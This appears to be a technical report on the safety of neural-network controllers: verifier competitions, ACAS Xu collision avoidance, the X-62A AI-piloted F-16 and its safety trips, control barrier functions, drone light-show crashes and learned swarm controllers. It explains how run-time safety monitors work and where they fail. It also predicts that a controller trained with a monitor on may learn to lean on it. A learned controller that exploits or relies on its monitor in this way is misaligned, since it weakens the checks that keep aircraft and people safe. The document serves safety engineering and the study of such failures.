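Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The second-placed tool, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, gave none. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) described inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the two rounded differently. A proof about exact arithmetic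 may therefore not quite apply to the aircraft's computer. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would greatly reduce the need to trust the verifier.

### Adding the aircraft's motion

Each ACAS Xu property in the table is about a single piece of advice, and none mentions a collision. A network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" every second would satisfy the property about an intruder directly ahead, because it would never advise "clear of conflict", but its aircraft would fly more or less straight into the intruder.

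Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, which combines the network with equations for the aircraft's motion. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, works out all the advice the network could give, and calculates the positions and speeds the aircraft could have a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from those positions and speeds. The main difficulty is that each calculated set is slightly too large, and the excess builds up. If every step made the set 5 percent too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times its true width and might include crashes that could never happen.

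*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks would avoid collisions from every starting position. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier cells could lead to them if the aircraft followed the networks' advice. The networks could not reliably prevent collisions, even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight.

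A proof of safety under such generous assumptions would have meant little for real flights, but a failure is much stronger evidence because a real intruder might fly straight. The networks were an early prototype, but Reluplex had proved several properties of these same networks.

Newer designs make more use of the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier divides the inputs into boxes and checks whether the network's advice in each box agrees with the table. The aircraft carries the relevant part of the table as a backup. In an earlier study, this backup took up at most 162 kilobytes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) replaces the network with a compact diagram of yes-or-no questions that stores the table. A weapon's designers could not use either method for target recognition because they have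 no table of correct answers for camera images.

### Proofs for quadrotors

Closed-loop verification is a smaller field, and four tools worked on 12 problems in a separate competition (Sasaki et al., 2026). But closed-loop methods now apply to controllers about as large as those that fly real drones. One test case in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, such as position, speed and tilt. The quadrotor's controller has three layers of 64 units, like the one that won in Abu Dhabi. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a smaller controller and calculates bounds on where the drone could go, to check that the drone reaches its target without entering unsafe areas.

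Training a controller so that a proof exists may be easier than looking for one afterwards. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a quadrotor controller and its proof together in less than ten minutes. They proved that within a certain region of the drone's ten state variables, any two flights under the same plan grow steadily closer. The effect of a gust that pushes the drone off its path therefore fades, as long as the drone stays in the region.

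All these results apply to a mathematical model of a drone. The Delft team's drone crashed because hard manoeuvres pushed its accelerometer past its limit, and a proof would cover that failure only if the model included the limit. In one category of the 2026 competition, the model is even further from a real drone because, to make verification easier, the researchers replaced the equations for a quadrotor's motion with a small neural network that approximates them. Two tools answered all 80 questions about the controller's stability, but their proofs apply to the approximation. Flight tests would still have to show how closely it matches a real quadrotor.

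### What nobody can write down

A proof has advantages over testing that would be valuable for weapons. It covers every input within its range, so an opponent cannot find an exception there by searching harder. Retraining is also less of a problem, because engineers can rerun the proof on the new weights, in minutes if the network is small.

All of this depends on having a property to prove. "Avoid this aircraft" translates easily into mathematics:

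for every starting situation in *S* and every time *t* up to *T*: distance between the aircraft at time *t* > *d*

People may disagree about the safe distance *d* or which situations belong in *S*, but every term is a number or a set of numbers. The corresponding statement for a weapon with a camera would be:

for every image *x*: if the network orders an attack on *x*, then Lawful(*x*)

A proof would need a formula that defines "lawful" in terms of pixels. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 numbers, and no one knows a formula that picks out the images showing a truck, let alone a lawful target. Even the inputs are hard to specify. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but only a few make sense, and nobody can describe which ones.

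For this reason, researchers have mostly proved something else about image networks, as *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains. They take one photograph *x* and prove that the label stays the same for every image *x*′ that differs from it by at most ε in any pixel:

for every *x*′ within ε of *x*: label(*x*′) = label(*x*)

This is called local robustness. It rules out some attacks that use barely visible patterns, but it covers only near-copies of one photograph and does not require the label to be right. If a network labels an ambulance "military truck", a verifier may be able to prove that it will give the same label after any small change to the picture.

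*Generate and Verify* (2020) proposes a way to cover more varied images. A second network, the generator, turns a few meaningful numbers into a picture, and the verifier analyses both networks together. The 2026 competition included an example in which a generator draws a car at a given distance and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The winner proved this for 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can draw from the chosen range of numbers, but someone still has to test experimentally whether real roads look like those pictures. *CAMUS* proposes doing the same with a simulator, an approach that has the same limitation.

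Better tools would make it possible to prove more about recognition. The language for writing properties is also improving, although *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists its limits among the field's main challenges. But a truck carrying wounded soldiers can look identical from the air to one carrying ammunition, and the camera then produces the same *x* for both. Even with a perfect verifier and a perfect recognition network, any formula that uses only *x* must give the same answer for both trucks, so it is wrong about one of them. The formula would need more information, such as what people on the ground know about the cargo.

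Engineers can specify other parts of a weapon's behaviour much as they specify ACAS Xu's. The rules "never attack outside this area", "never attack after this time" and "never attack after a recall signal" depend only on a position, a clock and a radio message, and simple overrides can also enforce them in flight. But a proof about the area would rely on the drone's estimate of its position. If that estimate is wrong by three streets, the drone could attack outside the area without violating the proved property.

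## The X-62A fighter: flying a learned pilot inside safety limits

When engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can put a simpler program between it and the aircraft to override dangerous commands. They call this run-time assurance. The US Air Force has relied on it to let learned controllers fly a full-sized fighter with people on board, before anyone outside the project could tell how reliable those controllers were.

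The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme DARPA began in 2019. Its test problem was the dogfight, in which two aircraft at close range each try to get behind the other. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes a feasibility study in which eight companies built learned controllers, called agents in the programme, and entered them in knockout tournaments between simulated F-16s. In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated matches.

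That score was a poor guide to real flight. Nobody had yet trained the agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations also contained no rules on how "not to break the airplane". An agent could therefore win with turns that might have damaged a real F-16.

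### From the simulator to a real opponent

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, three companies and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory flew their AI agents on it over several days, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that having the X-62A let the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major problems but said the flights differed in some ways from the simulations.

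Shield AI, one of the companies, reports in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and engineers built it into the training. The company says later flights were more precise and safer. Shield AI also let an agent fly only if it "killed" its opponent in more than 90 percent of offensive fights and "died" in fewer than 10 percent of defensive ones.

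In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

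By the official count, the X-62A made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, with changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but DefenseScoop (2024), like the official count, gives 21 as the total.

### What protected the pilots, and what the Air Force disclosed

A fight ended if the aircraft crossed certain limits, which Shield AI says included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. The aircraft also had a system of "safety trips" that the Test Pilot School had used since the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety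 pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this was why "completely unproven robots" could fly the jet at no more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights, and Kohler writes that they never had to use the switch that disengages the AI. Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. But the switch is separate from the automatic trips, and Kohler doesn't say how often those trips disconnected an agent. Officials also refused to say how often the agents beat the human pilot, citing "national security reasons" (Defense One, 2024). Outsiders therefore don't know how well the agents fought or how much they depended on the safety system.

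The 21 flights also cannot establish much about reliability. If no pilot had to intervene in any of them, the chance of an intervention on each flight is below about 13 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This assumes the software stayed the same throughout. The flights are good evidence that the team could test such agents safely, which is the more modest conclusion Hefron gave Defense News (2024).

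### Since the dogfights

The flights continued in 2024, and in May of that year Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat. Fortune (2024) reported that the service was planning for more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, the first of them by 2028. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A was still far from combat, since it had no real sensors for the agents to use and the tests included no uncooperative opponents. The paper also says that one team got a liquid network, the type of design used in the camping-chair experiments, into live flight in only six months.

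The Air Force has since filled part of the sensor gap. In April 2026, agents used live infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). This count doesn't give a success rate. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, adds that parallel tests covered "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

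In another project, students and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to evade missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that they also tried software that checks whether an agent flies as it did in simulation. This check could be valuable because an agent can stay within every height and speed limit and still behave strangely in new conditions.

The work has also spread to a small fleet of standard F-16s modified under a programme called VENOM. In July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot on board can turn the AI on or off with a switch. The next phase will involve several agents and combat beyond visual range. James Valpiani, who managed the work, told DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether people can trust it. The X-62A's operators received more than 30 proposals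 for three research projects in 2027 and 2028, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

Companies are building fighters with no cockpit. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury has flown alongside crewed F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*), and Shield AI is developing a jet that takes off vertically (Williams, 2026, *Back to life*). The last step of every safety trip on the X-62A is a human taking the controls, but an aircraft with nobody on board needs something else to take over.

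### How run-time assurance works

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, as their main example. The pilot was the unreliable controller that day, but the method is the same for a neural network:

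1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft's motion to predict where it is heading.
3. A switching rule lets the command through if the aircraft could still recover afterwards. If not, it substitutes the backup's command.
4. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already checked, until the rule returns control.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count as safe only those states that break no limit and from which the backup can still avoid breaking one.

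Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the rule and the backup, however complicated the main controller is, and they can retrain the controller without repeating that work. The Air Force Research Laboratory explains that teams could update an agent on the X-62A and fly it again within hours. The new agent might fight worse than the old one, but the safety trips did not depend on how it had been trained.

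### A barrier in one dimension

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). From a speed of *v* it needs *v*/5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/(2 × 5) metres. If the wall is 20 metres away, the drone can stop in time only if:

*v* ≤ √(2 × 5 × 20) ≈ 14 metres per second

A monitor could wait until the drone reached this limit and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Here the function is the distance the drone would have left over if it braked now:

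*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2 × 5)

where *d* is the distance to the wall. While *h* is zero or more, the drone can still stop. The barrier rule limits how fast *h* may shrink, for example:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*h*

When the margin *h* is 10 metres, the drone may shrink it by at most 10 metres per second. At 1 metre, the limit is 1 metre per second, and at zero, *h* may not shrink at all. So if *h* starts above zero, it never falls below zero.

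To turn this into a limit on commands, let *u* be the drone's acceleration towards the wall. The distance *d* shrinks at *v* metres per second, and the braking distance grows at *v* × *u*/5. Putting these into the rule gives:

*u* ≤ 5 × (*h*/*v* − 1)

For a drone flying at 10 metres per second, the limit is:

| Distance to wall | Distance to spare (*h*) | What the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Speed up by at most 5 m/s² |
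| 20 m | 10 m | Hold speed, but not speed up |
| 15 m | 5 m | Brake by at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | Brake by the full 5 m/s² |

The monitor lets through any command within the limit and reduces any command that exceeds it to the limit. As long as *h* is not negative, the drone can always comply, because the rule never requires braking harder than 5 m/s². Finding a function with this property is the difficult part for a real aircraft, which turns, climbs and can't stop in mid-air.

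### A test pilot attacks the limits

In September 2024 researchers flew a system based on this theory on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it avoids the need for a ready-made formula. The software keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a level U-turn at that moment, and uses the smallest margin along the predicted path as *h*. It then mixes two commands:

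command flown = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

The weight *λ* is close to 0 when *h* is large and rises to 1 as *h* falls to zero. If the pilot commands 3 g (three times the force of gravity) and the backup commands 1 g, a *λ* of one half gives 2 g.

A human test pilot acted as the bad controller and tried to break through an altitude floor, a ceiling and the edge of a permitted area. In 14 tests over five flights, the system kept the aircraft inside these limits. The pilot once tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden airspace, but the aircraft kept flying along its edge.

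The limit on g-force was less firm. The measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g on several occasions, because the control response of a real F-16 is more complicated than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues report these overshoots but also write that every test satisfied the limits. The aircraft bounced gently when the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, and the system intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

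An attack by a skilled person is a much better test than ordinary flying because the person looks for weaknesses. It still doesn't quite match the test a neural network would provide, since a network can change its commands many times a second in patterns no human hand would produce.

### Where the protection can fail

The monitor can protect the aircraft reliably only if its data is correct. If the drone in the example flies at its limit of 14 metres per second and estimates that the wall is 20 metres away when it is really 15, it brakes fully and still hits the wall at about 7 metres per second. When a faulty sensor made the Delft racing drone's position estimate wrong, a monitor using the same estimate would have been wrong too. Giving the monitor a separate sensor reduces this risk. Auto GCAS checks its data and does not act if a system it relies on has failed, because with bad data it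 might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This leaves the pilot without its protection while the fault lasts.

The backup can also be dangerous. A level U-turn keeps an aircraft out of forbidden airspace but could take it into the path of another aircraft, and the system flown in 2024 did not yet avoid collisions. Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might cross the edge of a permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. For a weapon near a border or a town, that priority could have serious consequences. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) shows one way to look for such problems in advance by analyzing the hazards of a neural-network aircraft controller and its monitor.

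Designers can allow for errors by adding margins, but these limit performance. If they assume that the drone brakes at only 4 m/s² and that the wall may be 3 metres closer than it seems, the highest permitted speed at 20 metres falls from about 14 to 12 metres per second. Too much caution can even make people less safe. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. They studied when pilots would pull up and decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

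A learned controller may also come to depend on the monitor. Some developers keep the monitor on during training, which prevents crashes while the network still flies badly. But if the reward formula doesn't penalize interventions, it doesn't encourage the network to slow down before a wall, because the monitor will brake anyway. This is a prediction from how reinforcement learning works, and it would be easy to test by measuring how often the trained controller crashes with the monitor off.

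The effect could be large. Suppose a monitor works 98 percent of the time, the reliability Hobbs and colleagues give for Auto GCAS. If the controller needs rescuing on one flight in 100, the two together fail on about one flight in 5,000, but if it needs rescuing on every flight, they fail on one in 50. Penalizing the controller for each intervention should reduce the problem, as should separately requiring it to stay within limits unaided. Shield AI seems to have done something like the second, since it made "near-zero safety violations" a priority for its agents. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller.

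### Why a monitor cannot check the target

None of the X-62A's 200 safety limits concerned the choice of target, so an agent could have attacked the wrong aircraft while staying within all of them. The opponent in the dogfights was a known F-16.

Run-time assurance works for height, speed and position because software can measure them and they change gradually, so a monitor can detect an approaching breach. No safety margin gradually shrinks before a drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, and there is no known formula for *h* in that case.

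A weapon has a good backup, which is not to fire. This is simple, always available and usually safe, except perhaps when the weapon is defending people from an incoming attack. The monitor that triggers it is harder to build, because it would have to detect a wrong target independently of the network that chose it. A second recognition network could catch some errors, but engineers could not verify it as they would an altitude limit, and it would probably make many of the same mistakes if it were trained on similar pictures.

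Limits on where and when a weapon may attack are still useful because they reduce the number of wrong targets it can reach, but someone has to set them. A boundary excluding the city would have prevented the Zaporizhzhia strike, but the operators had sent the drone there on purpose.

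## Many drones, one controller: two light-show crashes and a learned swarm

A monitor like the X-62A's protects one aircraft. When hundreds of drones fly close together with the same software, one wrong setting or gust of wind can bring down many at once. Accident investigators documented this at two light shows, in Melbourne in 2023 and Orlando in 2024. Neither involved a weapon or a learned controller. The investigators call both groups swarms, but the drones did not coordinate with one another. Each followed a flight path that people had prepared beforehand, so the accidents show what can go wrong in a group even without learning or coordination.

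### Melbourne: 427 drones in the harbour

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 small quadcopters over Victoria Harbour as part of a sporting event. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for two years, and its report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes the events almost second by second.

Each drone flew through its own list of timed positions, at times only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. None had sensors to detect the others, so they avoided collisions only by keeping to those positions and times. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second.

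Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured a wind of 7 metres per second at ground level. The pilot said the wind was probably stronger at the altitude of the show, but the crew took no more readings. Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were out of position, and another 78 went out of position over the next half-minute. The program moved the group out over the water anyway. There the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds, and drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones.

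The pilot's first order to hold position reached no drones, because the pilot had not selected any on the screen. A second order, five seconds later, reached every drone that was still connected, but the motors were too weak to hold the drones against the wind even at full power. Most sank slowly into the harbour while the screen still showed them holding position. The company lost 427 drones in the water, and divers recovered 236.

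Throughout the flight, the control screen showed the wind speed, estimated from the drones' tilt and motor speed. An update had added this feature a few months earlier, but neither pilot knew about it, and no alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators that seeing the figure would probably have been reason enough to stop the show. The company's wind plan also allowed the crew to test conditions by sending up one drone beforehand, but the pilot did not know this.

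The crew were also under pressure. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The pilot spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show to clear a boat's mast. The copilot, who was out of practice but was the company's chief remote pilot, said several times that conditions were suitable.

The company now has two approved pilots at every show, sends up single drones to measure the wind, and requires the crew to decide at several points in the launch sequence whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alarm, which the manufacturer said it was considering.

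Flying home is the obvious backup for a single drone in trouble, but ordering the whole group back at once would probably have caused many more collisions, because the drones could not detect one another. A backup that engineers have checked on one aircraft may therefore be dangerous when hundreds use it at once.

### Orlando: green lights and the wrong flight paths

On 21 December 2024, a drone at a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, struck a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* does not give a probable cause.

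This show also had 500 drones, but the wind was light. Shortly before the start, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew fixed the network and restarted the whole fleet. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two. At take-off the layers rose unevenly. The crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. As the drones moved to form their first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience.

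A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. In Orlando, the rotation brought the geofence, the boundary meant to contain the drones, too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further. The pilot judged that pausing the show would be more dangerous than continuing, and the remaining drones finished the show and landed.

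The green lights apparently showed correctly that each drone was ready to fly, but they did not show whether the drones had the right paths. Inspecting any single drone's motors or battery would not have revealed the mistake. The operator, Sky Elements, has proposed allowing more time before shows, giving its pilots more training, and having a senior pilot on call to verify that the crew has completed every step.

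### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers call this kind of accident a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share a flaw or meet the same condition. The wind was the shared condition in Melbourne, and the missing file and the rotation were shared faults in Orlando. Common causes can make a large group much less reliable than you would expect from the reliability of its individual drones.

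Take 100 drones, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* drones fail is:

C(100, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* drones out of 100. Adding up the results for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives about 0.00000008, so ten or more drones fail on about one mission in 13 million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's 1 percent chance of failure comes from a cause that makes the whole group fail. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 100 drones fail together once in a thousand missions on average.

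| | All failures independent | One tenth from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given drone fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

An engineer who tested one drone, however often, would get the same failure rate in both cases. Sending more drones doesn't help either, because a shared cause brings down 200 as easily as 100.

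A clean record is also weaker evidence when a shared cause can make the whole group fail. Thirty missions with 100 drones each and no failures amount to 3,000 clean flights. If drones failed independently, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent per flight. But for a cause that affects the whole group, the missions are only 30 trials, and the rate could still be nearly 10 percent per mission.

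The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 training and public shows, with between 10 and 1,050 drones, without an incident. That record probably included thousands of individual drone flights, but 32 shows without an incident are still consistent with a major failure at one show in 11. The company's review listed the pilot's "significant confidence" in the fleet among its findings.

### How a learned swarm avoids collisions

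Drones with preset paths can't adapt when something goes wrong. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues at MIT (2024) trained a controller that instead reacts to whatever is nearby. They extended the barrier function, the safety margin that a monitor keeps above zero for a single aircraft, to groups of any size. GCBF stands for graph control barrier function, and the graph links each drone to everything it can sense.

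Each drone observes the relative position and velocity of other drones within a fixed radius. It also has its own goal and the points where its laser rangefinder would hit an obstacle. It receives nothing about the rest of the swarm. An ordinary network needs a fixed number of inputs, but the number of neighbours keeps changing, so the controller combines them in four steps:

1. A small network turns the data about each neighbour into a list of 128 numbers.
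2. Another network gives each neighbour a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
3. The program multiplies each list by its weight and adds the lists together.
4. A last network turns the combined list into a command.

The combined list has 128 numbers however many neighbours a drone has, just as an average is a single number whether it covers three values or 30. Every drone carries a copy of the same networks, so one trained controller can fly eight drones or a thousand. A neighbour's weight fades to zero near the edge of the sensing radius, so commands don't jump when a drone enters or leaves that radius.

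The experiments use the same barrier rule as the example of the drone and the wall: the margin *h* may shrink at a rate no greater than its current value. Nobody has a general formula for *h* for many drones with limited thrust, so a second set of networks learns it. During training, the program simulates what the current controller would do next. It labels a situation safe if no collision follows for a set number of steps, labels it unsafe if a collision is already happening, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. Training then pushes *h* above zero in safe situations and below zero in unsafe ones. It also pushes the controller towards the command that obeys the barrier rule while differing least from the command of a simple program that flies to the goal.

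Zhang, So and colleagues prove that if *h* satisfies the rule in every situation, and is positive only when there is no collision, then a swarm of any size that starts safe stays safe. They do not prove that the trained *h* meets these conditions, which they write would be "difficult, if not impossible" to verify. The theorem gives a reason why the method might work for large swarms, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

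### From eight drones to a thousand

The team trained the controller with eight drones and eight obstacles in about three hours, then simulated groups of up to 1,024. The safety rate, the share of drones that never collide with anything, stayed above 80 percent with more than 1,000 drones in a space where the team had also tested eight, more than 100 times the density. In roomier simulations with 128 obstacles, over 98 percent of the drones reached their goals without a collision.

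This is impressive for a network that had trained only with seven neighbours, but it is still far from safe. At a rate of 80 percent, 200 of 1,000 drones hit something, and at 98 percent, 20 still crash or fail to arrive. The simulation also understates the danger, because drones that collide carry on flying. In Melbourne, falling drones hit others on the way down.

The controller succeeded less often when the simulated drones moved more like real ones. With realistic quadrotor motion, its success rate was above 55 percent, much better than the alternatives. The drones also reached their goals less often as crowding increased, because they blocked one another and the controller had no way to resolve the deadlock.

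In real flights, up to eight palm-sized quadcopters swapped places across a circle. Six of them did so 32 times without a collision, and another eight times with large obstacles in the way. As with the Melbourne pilot's 32 shows, 32 flights without a collision only put the failure rate per flight below about 9 percent. The drones were also less independent than the design suggests, because a single laptop calculated all their commands and base stations around the room supplied their positions. A fault in either could have affected the whole group.

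### Coordination by sight

In some newer swarms, each drone carries everything it needs on board and exchanges no messages with the others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained a network that turns images from a depth camera, which measures distances, directly into commands. Their simulator's formulas are simple enough that they could use calculus to work out how each command affects later collisions, so training needs only about a tenth as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained network runs on a $21 computer.

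Six real drones with this controller flew through a narrow gate and around moving obstacles. They waited for and followed one another and resolved conflicts over who went first, although training did not explicitly reward cooperation. The training formula penalised deviating from the target speed, flying too close to other objects and moving jerkily. The team reported a 90 percent success rate in tests with one drone, which does not measure how often the group succeeds.

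*LEARN* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a system for tiny quadcopters, which swapped goals and settled conflicts without communicating, with few collisions even in crowded tests. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), six four-legged robots in a forest took turns at narrow passages, again without a programmed rule. Walking robots can stop and wait more easily than aircraft can.

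Drones can also behave this way without learning. *SwarmNxt* (2026) describes six drones that swapped positions using a conventional planner. An engineer can read and change the planner's safety distance, which is 0.45 metres. The Shanghai drones also keep apart, but their program contains no such number to check.

### Failures that no single drone can show

Waiting at a gate is an emergent behaviour, one that arises from interactions between drones and is absent in a drone flying alone. It was useful here, but harmful behaviour can arise in the same way. If each drone yields whenever another is close, two drones may take turns, but 50 may all wait for one another.

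Simulations of a hand-designed swarm show that such trouble can be rare and depend on the swarm's size. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), all 720 runs without a safety filter ended in collisions, and none did with the filter. Across 21,088 runs of all kinds, drones overlapped in only five, and very slightly. Four of those five were traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, where the filter repeatedly found no safe move for a drone and chose the least bad one. Tests with 20 drones might never have produced such a jam.

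In a cascade, one drone's failure causes others. Suppose each falling drone brings down *r* more on average. One initial failure then leads to this many losses in total:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit and the failures may spread through the whole group. Flying closer together raises *r*, so a formation that is safe at 5 metres' spacing may not be safe at 1.5 metres, even with the same drones.

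Drones can also pass on wrong information. Suppose a recognition network mistakes an empty patch of road for a truck one time in 20. Two drones with independent errors would both make this mistake only one time in 400, so agreement between them would be good evidence. But if the second drone is repeating the first one's report, its agreement adds no evidence. The same is nearly true if it runs the same network on a similar view, so matching reports from ten such drones may be little better evidence than a single report.

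Lost links cause trouble for swarms that depend on messages. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, flew eight drones outdoors with a programmed safety check. Each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcast that box to the others. If a drone's own box overlapped one it received, it acted to avoid a collision.

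The check took about half a second, mostly for broadcasting. In that time, two drones flying towards each other at 10 metres per second each would get 10 metres closer. If a drone's message does not arrive, its neighbours' check leaves that drone out. A bad position estimate is worse, because the drone's box arrives on time but describes the wrong place.

The eight drones avoided all collisions, but the team flew all eight together only six times. Even that much testing is unusual. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 research papers on swarms and found that 8 percent included any outdoor experiment and only 1 percent included one with more than three drones. Most of what researchers know about large swarms therefore comes from simulations and from experiments in indoor halls with excellent positioning.

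### When one member behaves differently

A swarm may also include a drone that an enemy has captured or hacked, or one running an old version of the software. The MIT controller's safety depends on every drone following the same policy. During training, its networks adapt to neighbours that also give way, and the training does not include neighbours that fail to do so.

In one real-world test, a person carried a drone among the flying ones, and they kept clear of it. This is encouraging, but the carried drone was only an obstacle. The test did not include a trusted member of the group that sends false reports. Drones that coordinate by sight are partly protected from false reports because they accept no messages, but they also get no information about what is out of view.

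The need for identical drones conflicts with variety, the usual remedy for common-cause failure. If half the drones had a different recognition network or position sensor, one fault would be less likely to disable them all. But a mixed group is harder to coordinate, and engineers have to test each combination. Training each controller with varied partners, as the Zurich racing team did, may be a compromise.

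### What a test of one drone can establish

Flying one drone is a good way to test for a condition that affects every drone in the same way. The ATSB concluded that a single drone sent up before the Melbourne show would very probably have met the same wind as the other 500. Likewise, testing one copy of a recognition network can reveal a mistake that all the copies share.

Testing a single drone cannot reveal jams, cascades or false confirmations, because these need at least two drones. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of drones. Eight drones form 28 pairs, 100 form 4,950 and 500 form 124,750. Tests with eight drones provide some evidence about close encounters between a few aircraft, but little about overloaded radio channels or a jam of 150 drones.

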